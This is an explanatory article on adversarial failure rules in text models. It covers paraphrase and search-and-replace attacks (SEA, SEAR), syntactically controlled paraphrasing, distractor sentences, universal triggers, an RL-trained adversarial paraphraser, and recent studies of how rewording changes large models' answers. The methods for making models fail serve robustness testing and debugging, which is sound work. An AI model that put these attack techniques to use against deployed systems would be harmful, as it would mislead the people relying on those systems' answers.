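# Searching for edits that make text models fail by rule

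## What is a failure rule in a text model?

A failure rule is a stated edit to a text that, wherever it applies, turns many of a language model's correct answers into wrong ones. In 2018, for example, a question-answering model gave the right answer, "Trade unions", to the question "What is the NASUWT?", which concerns a British teachers' union. To "What's the NASUWT?" it answered "Teachers in Wales". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, applied the same contraction across a whole set of questions, and 2% of the model's correct answers became wrong. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language.)

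Ordinary testing tends to miss this kind of weakness. Developers usually gather test questions in the same way as training questions, so a phrasing that is rare in the training set is also rare in the test set, and a model that fails on it can still score well. From 2018 on, researchers therefore wrote programs that search for damaging edits. Some paraphrase one input at a time, others look for search-and-replace rules, and others look for universal triggers, which are fixed strings that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input.

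### Tasks and models

The experiments use four tasks:

- In sentiment classification, the model reads a review and labels it positive or negative.
- In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. After "A man is asleep on a train", the hypothesis "A man is awake" is a contradiction, while "The man is going to work" remains open. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced the standard collection of such pairs, SNLI.
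- In reading comprehension, the model answers a question about a passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected more than 100,000 questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of the passage, so the model only has to mark where it begins and ends. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit for words that overlap with the correct answer.
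- In visual question answering, the model answers a question about a picture. The system that Ribeiro and colleagues examined chose among four possible answers.

Most of the early models were networks built on word embeddings, which give each word a vector (a row of numbers) so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, while ELMo, a later method, computes a word's vector from the sentence around it. BiDAF, the SQuAD model in the opening case, and fastText, a very simple text classifier, are both built on word embeddings. Google trained BERT, released in 2018, to fill in missing words in a large body of text, and users then trained it further on a single task. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues a text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word).

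### Single failures, rules and flip rates

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2019 survey by Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, defines this formally. A model f gives an input x its correct label y, and the attacker looks for a change η such that f(x + η) ≠ y, although an ideal model would still answer y. In a targeted attack, the attacker seeks one particular wrong label. A model is oversensitive if it changes its answer after an edit that should not matter, as happens when "What is" is contracted to "What's".

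The attacker's access to the model limits the search. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs and must search by trying inputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and gradients, which indicate how a slight change in each part of the input would raise or lower the model's error. Ribeiro and colleagues worked with black-box access. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used gradients to find the triggers in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, but anyone can paste a finished trigger into a text without access to the model.

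The wrong answer about the NASUWT is a local failure, since it concerns one input. The contraction becomes a rule only when it causes failures on many inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted rules because people who debug a model have little patience for long lists of single failures and may not see what the failures have in common.

A rule's flip rate is the share of a model's correct predictions that become wrong after the rule is applied. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a rule replaces "color" with "colour". The word occurs in 50 questions, 40 of which the model answered correctly. After the replacement, the model gets 24 of those 40 wrong, so the flip rate is 24/800, or 3%.

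That figure is small even though the rule made the model fail on 24 of the 40 correctly answered inputs it applied to, or 60%. Nie (2019), a reading-group commentary titled *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, makes this point about a real rule of the same form, which had a flip rate of 2.2% on visual questions. If only 2.2% of the questions contained "color", the rule succeeded every time it applied. A low flip rate can therefore mean that a rule rarely works or that it rarely applies. A universal trigger applies to every input, so this ambiguity does not arise. Researchers who build triggers often report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives a wrong output or the one the attacker chose.

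Accuracy can hide flips because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. If the replacement in the invented case also corrects 6 of the 10 wrong answers, accuracy falls only from 80% to 78.2%. The same cancelling occurs in much later models. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put paraphrased factual and mathematical questions to 13 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and several sizes of Qwen 3. Accuracy typically changed by five percentage points or less. For one small Qwen model, accuracy on a set of factual questions did not change, yet on 23% of them the verdict on its answer to the original wording (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the majority verdict across wordings. Human annotators agreed that the paraphrases kept the original meaning in 92–98% of sampled cases, so changes in meaning can explain only a small part of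 these differences.

### From images to text

The term "adversarial example" comes from work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a picture x that a network f classified correctly and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign a label l of their choosing. They minimised ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, keeping every pixel within its permitted range. They could not solve this exactly, so they used an approximate search, which succeeded on every picture they tried with changes that people could hardly see. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture in one series "ostrich", whatever it showed.

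Each of those changes fitted a single picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2017, asked whether one change could serve for most pictures. Their program went through 10,000 training images in turn. Whenever the current perturbation left an image's label unchanged, the program added the smallest further push that would change it, and then cut the total back to a fixed size limit. It repeated these passes until the perturbation fooled enough of the images. On 50,000 new images, perturbations made in this way for six networks changed the label in 78% to 94% of cases, though no pixel moved by more than 10 on a scale of roughly 250. (The count includes pictures that the network had labelled wrongly to begin with, so it is not quite a flip rate.)

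These methods do not carry over directly to text because text consists of discrete tokens from a fixed list. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a small step away from the vector for "movie" usually leads to a point that matches no word. Zhang and colleagues also point out that readers notice a changed word but overlook a changed pixel.

The harder problem is that a small edit to a sentence can change its meaning. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper on images, can describe a harmless change as a small numerical distance between two pictures, because a panda with slightly altered pixels is still a panda. Sentences have no comparable measure. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse the right answer, and a model that then changes its label has made no mistake. Anyone who claims to have found a failure in a text model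 therefore has to show that the old answer is still right.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) left the question and the original passage unchanged and added one distracting sentence to the end of the passage. One passage stated that John Elway had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asked for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in that game. After they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean".

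To make such a sentence, a program first altered the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. It then chose a false answer of the right type and combined it with the altered question into a statement, using about 50 handwritten grammar rules. Online workers corrected the result and discarded sentences that contradicted the true answer. The program then picked the version that most reduced the model's performance from the remaining set of up to five.

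Adding a distracting sentence cut the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75% to 36%. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but mostly because the procedure kept the worst result from several attempts, and people make occasional mistakes. With one distracting sentence picked at random, people scored 89.2%. Jia and Liang analysed four of the models most closely. In 96.6% of the cases where a distracting sentence turned a correct answer from these models into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from that sentence.

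Jia and Liang called this weakness overstability, the opposite of oversensitivity. The models failed to distinguish a sentence that answered the question from one that only shared many words with it. Training a BiDAF model on distracting sentences raised its score from 34.8 to 70.4 on the same kind of attack, but it scored only 39.2 when the added sentence moved to the start of the passage and used different false answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers common in its training data.

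Each distracting sentence is written for one passage and one question, but the recipe for writing it is general. People devised that recipe by hand, based on a guess about what the models were doing. The searches of 2018 and 2019 automated more of the discovery. Models built after 2017 also had this weakness. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that distracting material at the end of a prompt cut accuracy by up to 60% in models trained to reason step by step, although further training on such attacks restored much of the lost accuracy.

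### Grades of interpretability and recurrence

How much a failure rule reveals about a model depends on whether people can understand the rule and whether it also occurs in other models.

A rule can be interpretable to three grades. At the lowest, a person can state what the rule changes and where. "Replace 'color' with 'colour'" meets this standard, but a universal image perturbation doesn't, because nobody can put its faint pattern into words. At the middle grade, a person can also say why the rule works. For "colour", Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the training questions came mostly from Americans. At the highest grade, a person can use the explanation to predict new failures. If American spelling is the cause, then replacing "gray" with "grey" should also do damage, which anyone can check without another search. This grade is the hardest to meet, because a plausible explanation of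 a known failure is easy to produce and may be wrong.

Recurrence has four grades, based on how the model used to retest a rule differs from the model where the rule was found. The second model can be a retrained version of the first, have a different architecture (network design), be trained on different data, or belong to a later generation. A rule that disappears on retraining was a chance result of one training run. If a rule survives a change of architecture but not a change of data, the data are the more likely source.

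Szegedy and colleagues tried to separate the effects of design and data by splitting a set of handwritten digits into halves. Digits altered to fool one network caused 26% errors in a network with different layer sizes trained on the same half. They caused 6% errors in a network with the original layer sizes trained on the other half, compared with 2–3% for random noise of similar strength. Stronger versions of the same alterations raised the 26% to 98% and the 6% to 43%. Changing the training data thus seemed to protect a network more than changing its design. The evidence is uneven, though, because alterations made for the network with different layer sizes caused only 5–6% errors in the other two until the researchers strengthened them.

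Attacks also transferred unevenly between architectures. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed 39% to 74% of labels on networks other than the ones they were computed for. In text, transfer depended on the kind of edit. Jia and Liang's grammatical distractors, when chosen to fool one BiDAF model, cut the F1 scores of all four of their main models to between 33 and 37. A variant of the attack searched for strings of unrelated words. Those found against the same BiDAF model cut its F1 score to 4.8 but left two models of another design near 60.

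*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 kinds of rewording on eight recent open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Extra white space made the models lose 11.7% of their correct answers, while breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions made them lose 48.9%. The most harmful rewordings were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models (1 would mean identical rankings). Language models wrote and checked the rewordings, and no human judges confirmed that they kept the original meaning. The kinds of rewording are also less specific than a search-and-replace rule, and the models are smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. The similar rankings are evidence that weak spots recur across present-day models, but not that any particular rule from 2018 still works.

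## How does a search find paraphrases that change a model's answer?

Jia and Liang had avoided rewording the questions, partly because producing good paraphrases automatically was too hard at the time. Back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into another language and back, made automatic paraphrasing practical. The result usually differs a little from the original wording but keeps its meaning. Two searches from 2018 relied on this method. Ribeiro and colleagues used it both to reword a sentence and to score how close each rewording stayed to the original. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, used it to make training data for a program that rewrites a sentence in a chosen grammatical form.

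### Scoring paraphrases by back-translation

A semantically equivalent adversary (SEA) is a paraphrase x′ of an input x that keeps the meaning of x but changes the prediction of a model f, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x). Anyone who can query the model can check whether the prediction changed, but it is harder to write a program that checks whether the meaning stayed the same.

Translation models can help write paraphrases and penalise unnatural ones. They have learned which English sentences are likely, so they tend to give a garbled sentence a low probability even when it contains the right words. Ribeiro and colleagues decided against turning the original sentence and its paraphrase into vectors and measuring the distance between them, because such measures don't explicitly penalise unnatural sentences and the researchers would still have needed a way to write the paraphrases.

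Ribeiro's group used Portuguese and French as pivot (intermediate) languages, and trained the translation models on two million English–Portuguese and one million English–French sentence pairs. Their program translates x into both languages and then combines the two routes back into English, which gives a probability P(x′|x) for any candidate paraphrase x′.

This raw probability is a poor guide to quality because all the possible outputs for one sentence share a total probability of 1. In an invented example, one question has many natural rewordings, and back-translation returns the unchanged question and five good paraphrases with probability 0.10 each. A second question has only one natural rewording, and back-translation returns the unchanged question and that paraphrase with probability 0.40 each. All six paraphrases are equally good, but the second question's paraphrase has four times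 the probability of the others. A single cut-off on the raw probability could therefore accept that paraphrase and reject the other five.

The semantic score corrects for this by dividing by the probability that back-translation returns the sentence unchanged:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

All six good paraphrases now score 1, since 0.10/0.10 and 0.40/0.40 both equal 1. The cap at 1 matters only when a paraphrase is more probable than the original wording. Suppose each question also has a clumsier candidate with a raw probability of 0.0002. It scores 0.0002/0.10 = 0.002 for the first question and 0.0002/0.40 = 0.0005 for the second.

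Ribeiro and colleagues set the minimum acceptable score by asking online workers whether generated candidates meant the same as the originals. They chose the cut-off that best separated the yes and no answers, which was 0.0008. The first clumsy candidate would pass and the second would fail. A translation model multiplies together a probability for every token, so one or two unusual word choices can shrink the total enormously. The threshold is therefore less lenient than it sounds, even though a paraphrase can pass while being 1,250 times less probable than the original.

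The ratio gives mediocre candidates high scores when P(x|x) is small, which happens when back-translation rarely reproduces the original exactly, perhaps because the sentence has an odd word. In practice the score also favoured common words and penalised changed prepositions too little, so people still had to check the results.

With the score in place, the search itself is short:

1. Generate a set of paraphrases with beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the most probable partial versions.
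2. Put the paraphrases to the model in order, starting with the highest score.
3. Stop when the model's answer changes, or when the score falls below 0.0008.

The search uses the attacked model's answers only to decide when to stop, not to write the paraphrases, so black-box access is enough.

In one case, a visual question-answering model was given a picture and answered "Pink" to "What color is the tray?" The search found four rewordings that changed the answer to "Green". In order of score, they were "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?", "What color is it?" and "How color is tray?" The first two clearly mean the same as the original. The third is vaguer, although Ribeiro and colleagues still counted it as useful, and the fourth is ungrammatical. A user can take the highest-scoring rewording as the single best adversary, or keep several to look for patterns.

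The experiments used only inputs that the model had answered correctly, because a change from a wrong answer may not be an error. The highest-scoring adversary changed the answer and satisfied human raters for 36% of 100 visual questions and 26% of 100 sentences from film reviews.

Most of these edits are tiny, changing an average of 6.2 characters in a visual question and 9.0 in a review sentence. "Where are the men?" became "Where are the males?", "kind of meat" became "sort of meat", and "They are" became "They're". When online workers tried to fool the same models by hand, their successful edits averaged 18.1 characters in questions and 43.3 in review sentences, and they often rebuilt the sentence. One worker turned "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?" The automatic search missed such rewordings because translation models tend to keep the structure of the original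 sentence. These models were also inaccurate on long texts at the time, so the method worked only on single sentences.

### Choosing the sentence structure

The syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) of Iyyer and colleagues addresses the first of these limits. The user supplies a sentence and a grammatical form, and the network tries to rewrite the sentence in that form.

To train it, they needed a very large number of paraphrase pairs with different structures. They used ParaNMT-50M, which has more than 50 million pairs and more varied sentence structures than the alternatives. Its makers took English sentences that had Czech translations, machine-translated the Czech back into English, and paired each result with the original English sentence.

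Iyyer and colleagues ran a parser over both sentences in each of the 50 million pairs, which were too many to label by hand. A parser produces a tree that groups a sentence's words into phrases. For "She drove home." the top level is the whole sentence, the next level has a noun phrase ("She") and a verb phrase ("drove home"), and lower levels break those phrases into parts. The network received the first sentence of a pair and the tree of the second, and learned to produce the second sentence. It also trained on every pair in reverse, so that it would not simply learn the patterns in the translation program's output.

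Writing a complete tree for every paraphrase would be laborious, so users supply a parse template, which keeps only the top two levels of the tree. The template for "She drove home." specifies a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. In early tests where the network received only a template, the output was often short and formulaic and lost the original meaning. This was apparently because the network relied on the full tree to determine the length of the sentence and the order of its clauses.

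To solve this, a second network, the parse generator, first takes the original sentence's tree and the desired template and fills in a complete new tree. SCPN then generates a sentence to fit that tree. The generated trees matched their templates 99.9% of the time, but the finished sentences did so only 51.6% of the time (64.5% when SCPN received the real tree of a known paraphrase). Ordinary back-translation offers far less control. Its output had the target form in 11.1% of cases and repeated the form of the input in 28.7%.

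For the attacks, Iyyer and colleagues used the twenty most frequent templates in the collection. Not every sentence fits every template, and a poor fit can produce nonsense. For example, "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" became "look at the time the thief comes". Two filters removed much of this nonsense. The first kept only paraphrases whose n-gram overlap with the original (a measure of shared words and word sequences) was at least 0.5. The second required the vectors of the two sentences to have a similarity of at least 0.7.

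They tested the method on two datasets. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains sentences from film reviews, many of them long and complicated. SICK is a natural language inference dataset that consists almost entirely of short, simple sentences, and they reworded only the first sentence of each pair. They attacked a bidirectional LSTM, a pre-BERT type of network that reads a sentence in both directions. For each example, they drew ten of the twenty templates at random. As a baseline, they used the ten most probable results of plain back-translation through Czech. They counted an example as broken if the model classified the original correctly but got at least one paraphrase wrong.

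SCPN broke 41.8% of the SST examples and 33.8% of the SICK examples, while plain back-translation broke 20.2% and 20.4%. The back-translation baseline did not use Ribeiro and colleagues' semantic score, so these results do not compare SCPN with their search. Human raters found that the original label no longer fit some of the paraphrases from both methods.

The break rates look high partly because the model had up to ten chances to fail on each example. If every paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of misleading the model, ten paraphrases would break about 40% of the examples. Real paraphrases of one sentence aren't independent, but the extra attempts still raise the break rate, so it isn't comparable to the flip rate of a single rule, which gets one attempt per input.

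The two methods also caused errors through different kinds of edits. Like the SEA search, plain back-translation mostly swapped words, for instance changing "far more pleasurable" to "much more enjoyable". SCPN mostly moved phrases. The classifier correctly labelled "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", but mislabelled it when SCPN moved the second half to the front. A list of synonyms would not have uncovered that weakness, nor would a list of templates have uncovered the trouble with "colour".

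A template could be a failure rule. "Move the prepositional phrase to the front" is an instruction that people can understand and apply to new sentences, and knowing that it misleads a model particularly often would be valuable. But Iyyer and colleagues did not report a failure rate for each template. They pooled the results of ten random templates per example, so any of the ten could have broken a given example. They left the idea of choosing templates according to the attacked model's mistakes for later. Even with separate failure rates, a template would be a loose rule, because about half of the sentences didn't end up in the form it specified. The small edits of the SEA search are easier to turn into exact rules, which Ribeiro's group did next.

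### Paraphrase sensitivity in large language models

These searches found failures in models that were small by today's standards and were each trained for a single task. Large language models are trained on far more varied wording, but paraphrases still change their answers. The measured size of the effect depends on what a study counts.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six standard benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options did not change. On average, a model chose more than one answer across the six wordings for 15–30% of the questions. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, 28 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, five scored about the same and one improved. The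 models' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark.

Consistency alone is a poor measure of quality here. Six of the 34 models had almost identical scores of about 24%, which suggests that they picked the same option whatever the question. A model that does this is perfectly consistent but useless, and including such models inflates the average consistency. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent.

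A model may also score lower on paraphrases because it memorised the original questions, which had been public for years, rather than because the new wording confused it. Lunardi and colleagues found that slightly more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks, as we would expect if models had memorised them, but the trend was not statistically significant. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because paraphrases also turn some wrong answers into right ones. Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on reworded problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. For 22% of the problems it had got wrong in the original wording, it answered most of the reworded versions correctly.

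In the same experiment, GPT-4.1's score depended heavily on the method of counting. It solved 94.0% of the problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average across all wordings, but only 70.0% in every wording, with about eight paraphrases per problem. As with SCPN's break rate, one failure is enough to count against the model, so a single bad paraphrase can spoil a problem. Human annotators rejected about 8% of the GSM8K paraphrases, and if these were spread at random, about half of the problems would contain at least one faulty version. The strongest models, despite their differences, all solved between 67% and 74% of the problems in every wording, as would be expected if shared faults in the paraphrases limited their scores. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the test with a stricter filter, which raised human agreement to about 98%, a substantial gap remained. GPT-4.1 is therefore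 sensitive to wording, though probably less so than the 24-point difference suggests.

Step-by-step reasoning makes models less sensitive to paraphrasing, though the size of the effect varies widely between benchmarks. On harder mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, the largest Qwen 3 model in the study answered 76.7% of the problems correctly in every wording without long reasoning and 93.6% with it. On GSM8K, the figures were 67.9% and 71.1%.

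Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested synonyms and changes of sentence structure separately on 23 models. A language model replaced words with synonyms. For the structural changes, a parser identified which ones each sentence allowed, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, and a language model then made one of them. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points and structural changes by 1.64. GPT-5-mini, which scored 80.0% on the original questions, lost 9.3 points to synonyms and 1.8 to structural changes.

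In 2018, by contrast, structural paraphrases broke about twice as many SST examples as back-translations that mostly changed words. But the synonym edits on MMLU also reworded the answer options. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". That is no longer the established name of the theory, so a student might get the question wrong too. On SQuAD, where Kostić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the answer in the passage, the difference between the two kinds of edit was much smaller. GPT-5-mini's exact-match score fell 4.0 points with synonym edits and 3.0 with structural edits, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell 2.9 with each. These scores also come from a single rewritten version, whereas the 2018 attack counted the worst of up to ten paraphrases. The evidence doesn't settle which kind of change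 is more harmful in general.

None of these three studies looked for especially damaging paraphrases. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did, and it is the closest recent counterpart to the 2018 searches. The SEA search and SCPN generate paraphrases without any information about the model under attack. Yu's group instead trained a paraphraser on the model's mistakes, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many outputs and learns to favour those that earn a reward.

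One copy of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to paraphrase about 7,000 factual questions that a second copy could answer. It wrote several versions of each question, and a version received no reward if a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that its meaning had changed. In the first stage of training, the other versions received one reward for keeping the meaning and another for differing from each other. In the second stage, they received a reward only if they also led the second copy to a wrong or inexact answer, and the reward was larger if the answer was clearly wrong.

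Yu and colleagues then tried the finished paraphraser on other models. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong with a single paraphrase, and the share that became wrong with at least one of five paraphrases. SimpleQuestions supplied the training questions, while TruthfulQA is a separate set built around common misconceptions.

| Model answering | SimpleQuestions, one paraphrase | SimpleQuestions, any of five | TruthfulQA, one paraphrase | TruthfulQA, any of five |
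|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 73.7% | 45.5% | 85.8% |

GPT-5 was much more stable than the other models, but five attempts still turned about a quarter of its correct answers on SimpleQuestions into wrong ones. Better models have since been released, and these results don't show how they would do.

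The special training accounts for only part of the paraphraser's success. Before training, at least one of its five attempts made Qwen2.5-7B answer incorrectly on 72.1% of the TruthfulQA questions that model had originally answered correctly. Training raised this to 85.8%, roughly the level of DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model that received the same instructions but no special training (84.5%). With a single attempt, DeepSeek-V3 did better than the trained paraphraser (50.8% against 45.5%).

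The paraphraser did not produce a failure rule either. Yu and colleagues compared the paraphrases that caused errors with those that didn't. The harmful ones were slightly longer and more grammatically complex on average, but the two groups overlapped too much to be told apart by these traits. It was hard to describe what the paraphraser had learned about its target model, and the cause of the errors remained unknown.

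## How are single failures turned into a rule?

Because the edits found by the SEA search are small, a program can turn them into rules. If a model answers "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?" differently, the program can find the words that changed and store the change as a search-and-replace instruction. Ribeiro and colleagues called such an instruction a semantically equivalent adversarial rule (SEAR). Their algorithm proposes rules from the failures, discards those that often change the meaning, and picks a set small enough for a person to read.

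### Proposing candidate rules

A SEAR has the form a→c. It replaces the first occurrence of the words a (the antecedent) in a sentence with c (the consequent). For example, movie→film turns "Great movie!" into "Great film!"

The algorithm starts from a reference set of inputs that the model answers correctly and runs the SEA search on each. For every adversary it finds, it identifies the smallest unbroken stretch of words that must be replaced to turn the original sentence into the adversary. In the case above, the replacement is What→Which.

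Such a short rule may be too broad, since "what" and "which" are interchangeable only in some sentences. So the algorithm also proposes versions that include the word before the change, the word after it, or both. Here "what" is the first word of the question, so its only neighbour is "color", and the new candidate is What color→Which color. This rule is safer but much narrower, and does not apply to "What kind of floor is it?"

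To widen the rule again, the algorithm replaces words with part-of-speech tags, which are labels for a word's grammatical class. Each word in the antecedent can stay as it is or become a coarse tag such as NOUN or a finer tag such as WP, which covers the pronouns "what", "who" and "whom". A rule with a two-word antecedent therefore has up to nine versions, including What NOUN→Which NOUN and WP color→Which color. A tag can appear in the consequent only if it matches one in the antecedent, and it then stands for the same word. For example, What NOUN→Which NOUN changes "What kind of floor is it?" to "Which kind of floor is it?"

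The algorithm tries all of these versions on the other inputs, because a single failure isn't enough to determine which one has the right breadth.

### Filtering out rules that change the meaning

The algorithm applies each candidate rule to the reference inputs and checks the results with the semantic score from the SEA search. It keeps a rule only if at least 90% of its outputs count as equivalent to the original sentences.

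The rule What→Which fails this test. It works on "What type of road sign is shown?", but it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" Ribeiro and colleagues gave another example in their talk slides, "Which was I thinking?" The rule What NOUN→Which NOUN passes, because a question with a noun directly after "what" usually asks for one item of some kind, and "which" fits there too. The NOUN tag describes only grammar, but it restricts the rule to questions whose meaning usually stays the same.

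The 10% tolerance still lets some bad outputs through. In the published rule What VBZ→What's, VBZ is the tag for third-person singular verbs in the present tense. It covers "causes" as well as "is" and "has", so the rule would turn "What causes rain?" into "What's rain?", which is a different question. Even a few such outputs could matter, because failures are also rare. If a rule applies to 1,000 questions and changes 40 correct answers, the 100 bad outputs that the filter allows could account for all 40. The next step of the algorithm reduces this risk by counting a changed answer only if that output passes the semantic threshold. A person then checks the final list for mistakes in the semantic score.

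### Choosing a small set

If the algorithm simply ranked the remaining rules by the number of failures they cause, the list would be repetitive. What color→Which color, for instance, causes no failures that What NOUN→Which NOUN doesn't also cause. The algorithm instead looks for the set R of at most B rules that maximises

Σₓ maxᵣ S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x))

Here x runs over the reference inputs, r runs over the rules in R, and r(x) is the input after the replacement. SEA(x, r(x)) is 1 if the new sentence counts as equivalent and the model's answer changes, and 0 otherwise. S is the semantic score, between 0 and 1. An input adds nothing to the total if no rule in the set makes the model fail on it. If several rules make it fail, the input counts only once, with the highest of their scores. This is a weighted coverage problem.

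The lowest score that still counts as equivalent is 0.0008, so one failure with a score of 1 carries as much weight as 1,250 failures at that minimum. A rule that causes a few failures with very natural outputs can therefore beat a rule that causes many more with awkward ones.

Checking every possible set of rules would take far too long, because 1,000 candidates can form about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues used a greedy method, which picks the best single rule, then keeps adding the rule that improves the set most until the set is full.

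The following table shows a small example in which at most two rules can be chosen. The rules and questions come from the visual question-answering experiments and the talk, but the scores are invented. A dash means the rule does not apply.

| Question | What NOUN→Which NOUN | color→colour | WP VBZ→WP's |
|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the tray? | 0.8 | 1.0 | – |
| What color is the jet? | 0.6 | 0.9 | – |
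| What kind of floor is it? | 0.9 | – | – |
| What type of road sign is shown? | 0.5 | – | – |
| Who is holding the baby? | – | – | 0.7 |
| What has been cut? | – | – | 0.6 |
| Total for the rule alone | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The greedy method starts with What NOUN→Which NOUN, which has the highest total, then calculates what each remaining rule would add. The color→colour rule affects only two questions, and the first rule already covers both, so it adds just the improvement in their scores, (1.0 − 0.8) + (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.5. The contraction rule WP VBZ→WP's covers two new questions and adds its full 1.3. The method therefore picks the contraction rule and reaches 4.1, while the two rules with the highest totals would have reached only 3.3.

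The color→colour rule was worth 1.9 on its own but only 0.5 once another rule was in the set. A new rule adds to an input's contribution only if it beats the best score so far for that input, and that best score never falls as the set grows. The amount a given rule would add can therefore shrink or stay the same, but never grow, which makes the objective submodular. The objective is also monotone, which means that an extra rule never lowers the total.

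These two properties guarantee that the greedy method gets reasonably close to the best possible total. Suppose it has picked some rules and its total is still below that of the best possible set of B rules. Adding all B rules from the best set would close the gap. Since a rule adds less alongside others than alone, at least one of these rules would close at least 1/B of the gap by itself, and the greedy method picks a rule that is at least as good. Each pick therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/B) of the gap, and B picks leave at most (1 − 1/B)ᴮ of the original gap, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy total is therefore at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

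The greedy method can fall short of the best set when a broad rule overlaps with two narrower ones. For example, the method might choose two of three rules to cover six questions, with every score equal to 1. The broad rule causes failures on questions 2 to 5, and the narrower ones on questions 1 to 3 and 4 to 6. The greedy method takes the broad rule first and covers five questions in total, whereas the two narrower rules cover all six. Its result is 83% of the best possible, above the 75% that the formula guarantees for two rules.

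The guarantee holds only relative to other sets drawn from the same candidates. If the paraphrase search never produced a certain kind of edit, selecting among the candidates can't add it.

### The published rules

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the algorithm on three models: BiDAF for reading comprehension, a multiple-choice model for questions about images, and a fastText classifier for sentiment. They trained the classifier on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and tested it on sentences from IMDb, another film site, to imitate use on slightly unfamiliar data. In the table, VBD is the tag for a past-tense verb, ADV for an adverb (including "where" and "how"), and DET for a word such as "the".

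| Task | Rule | Example after the edit | Change in the model's answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | What VBZ→What's | What's the NASUWT? | Trade unions → Teachers in Wales | 2% |
| | What NOUN→Which NOUN | Which health problem did Tesla have in 1879? | nervous breakdown → relations | 1% |
| | What VERB→So what VERB | So what is a new trend in teaching? | Co-teaching → educational institutions | 2% |
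| | What VBD→And what VBD | And what did Tesla develop in 1887? | an induction motor → laboratory | 2% |
| | ?→?? | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km → more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
| Visual questions | What NOUN→Which NOUN | Which kind of floor is it? | Wood → Marble | 3.9% |
| | WP VBZ→WP's | Who's holding the baby? | Woman → Man | 3.3% |
| | color→colour | What colour is the jet? | Gray → Blue | 2.2% |
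| | ADV is→ADV's | Where's the jet? | Sky → Airport | 2.1% |
| Sentiment | is→was | Ray Charles was legendary. | positive → negative | 4% |
| | movie→film | Yeah, the film pretty much sucked. | negative → positive | 2% |
| | film→movie | Excellent movie. | positive → negative | 1% |
| | this→that | Now that is a movie I really dislike. | negative → positive | 1% |
| | DET NOUN is→it is | It is terrible. | negative → positive | 1% |

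Some of these failures are hard to excuse. Adding a second question mark changed 202 of BiDAF's correct answers. When the question asked for the length of the Rhine, the new answer was the population of Cologne. The sentiment classifier changed its prediction on sentences that still contained clear words like "excellent" and "terrible".

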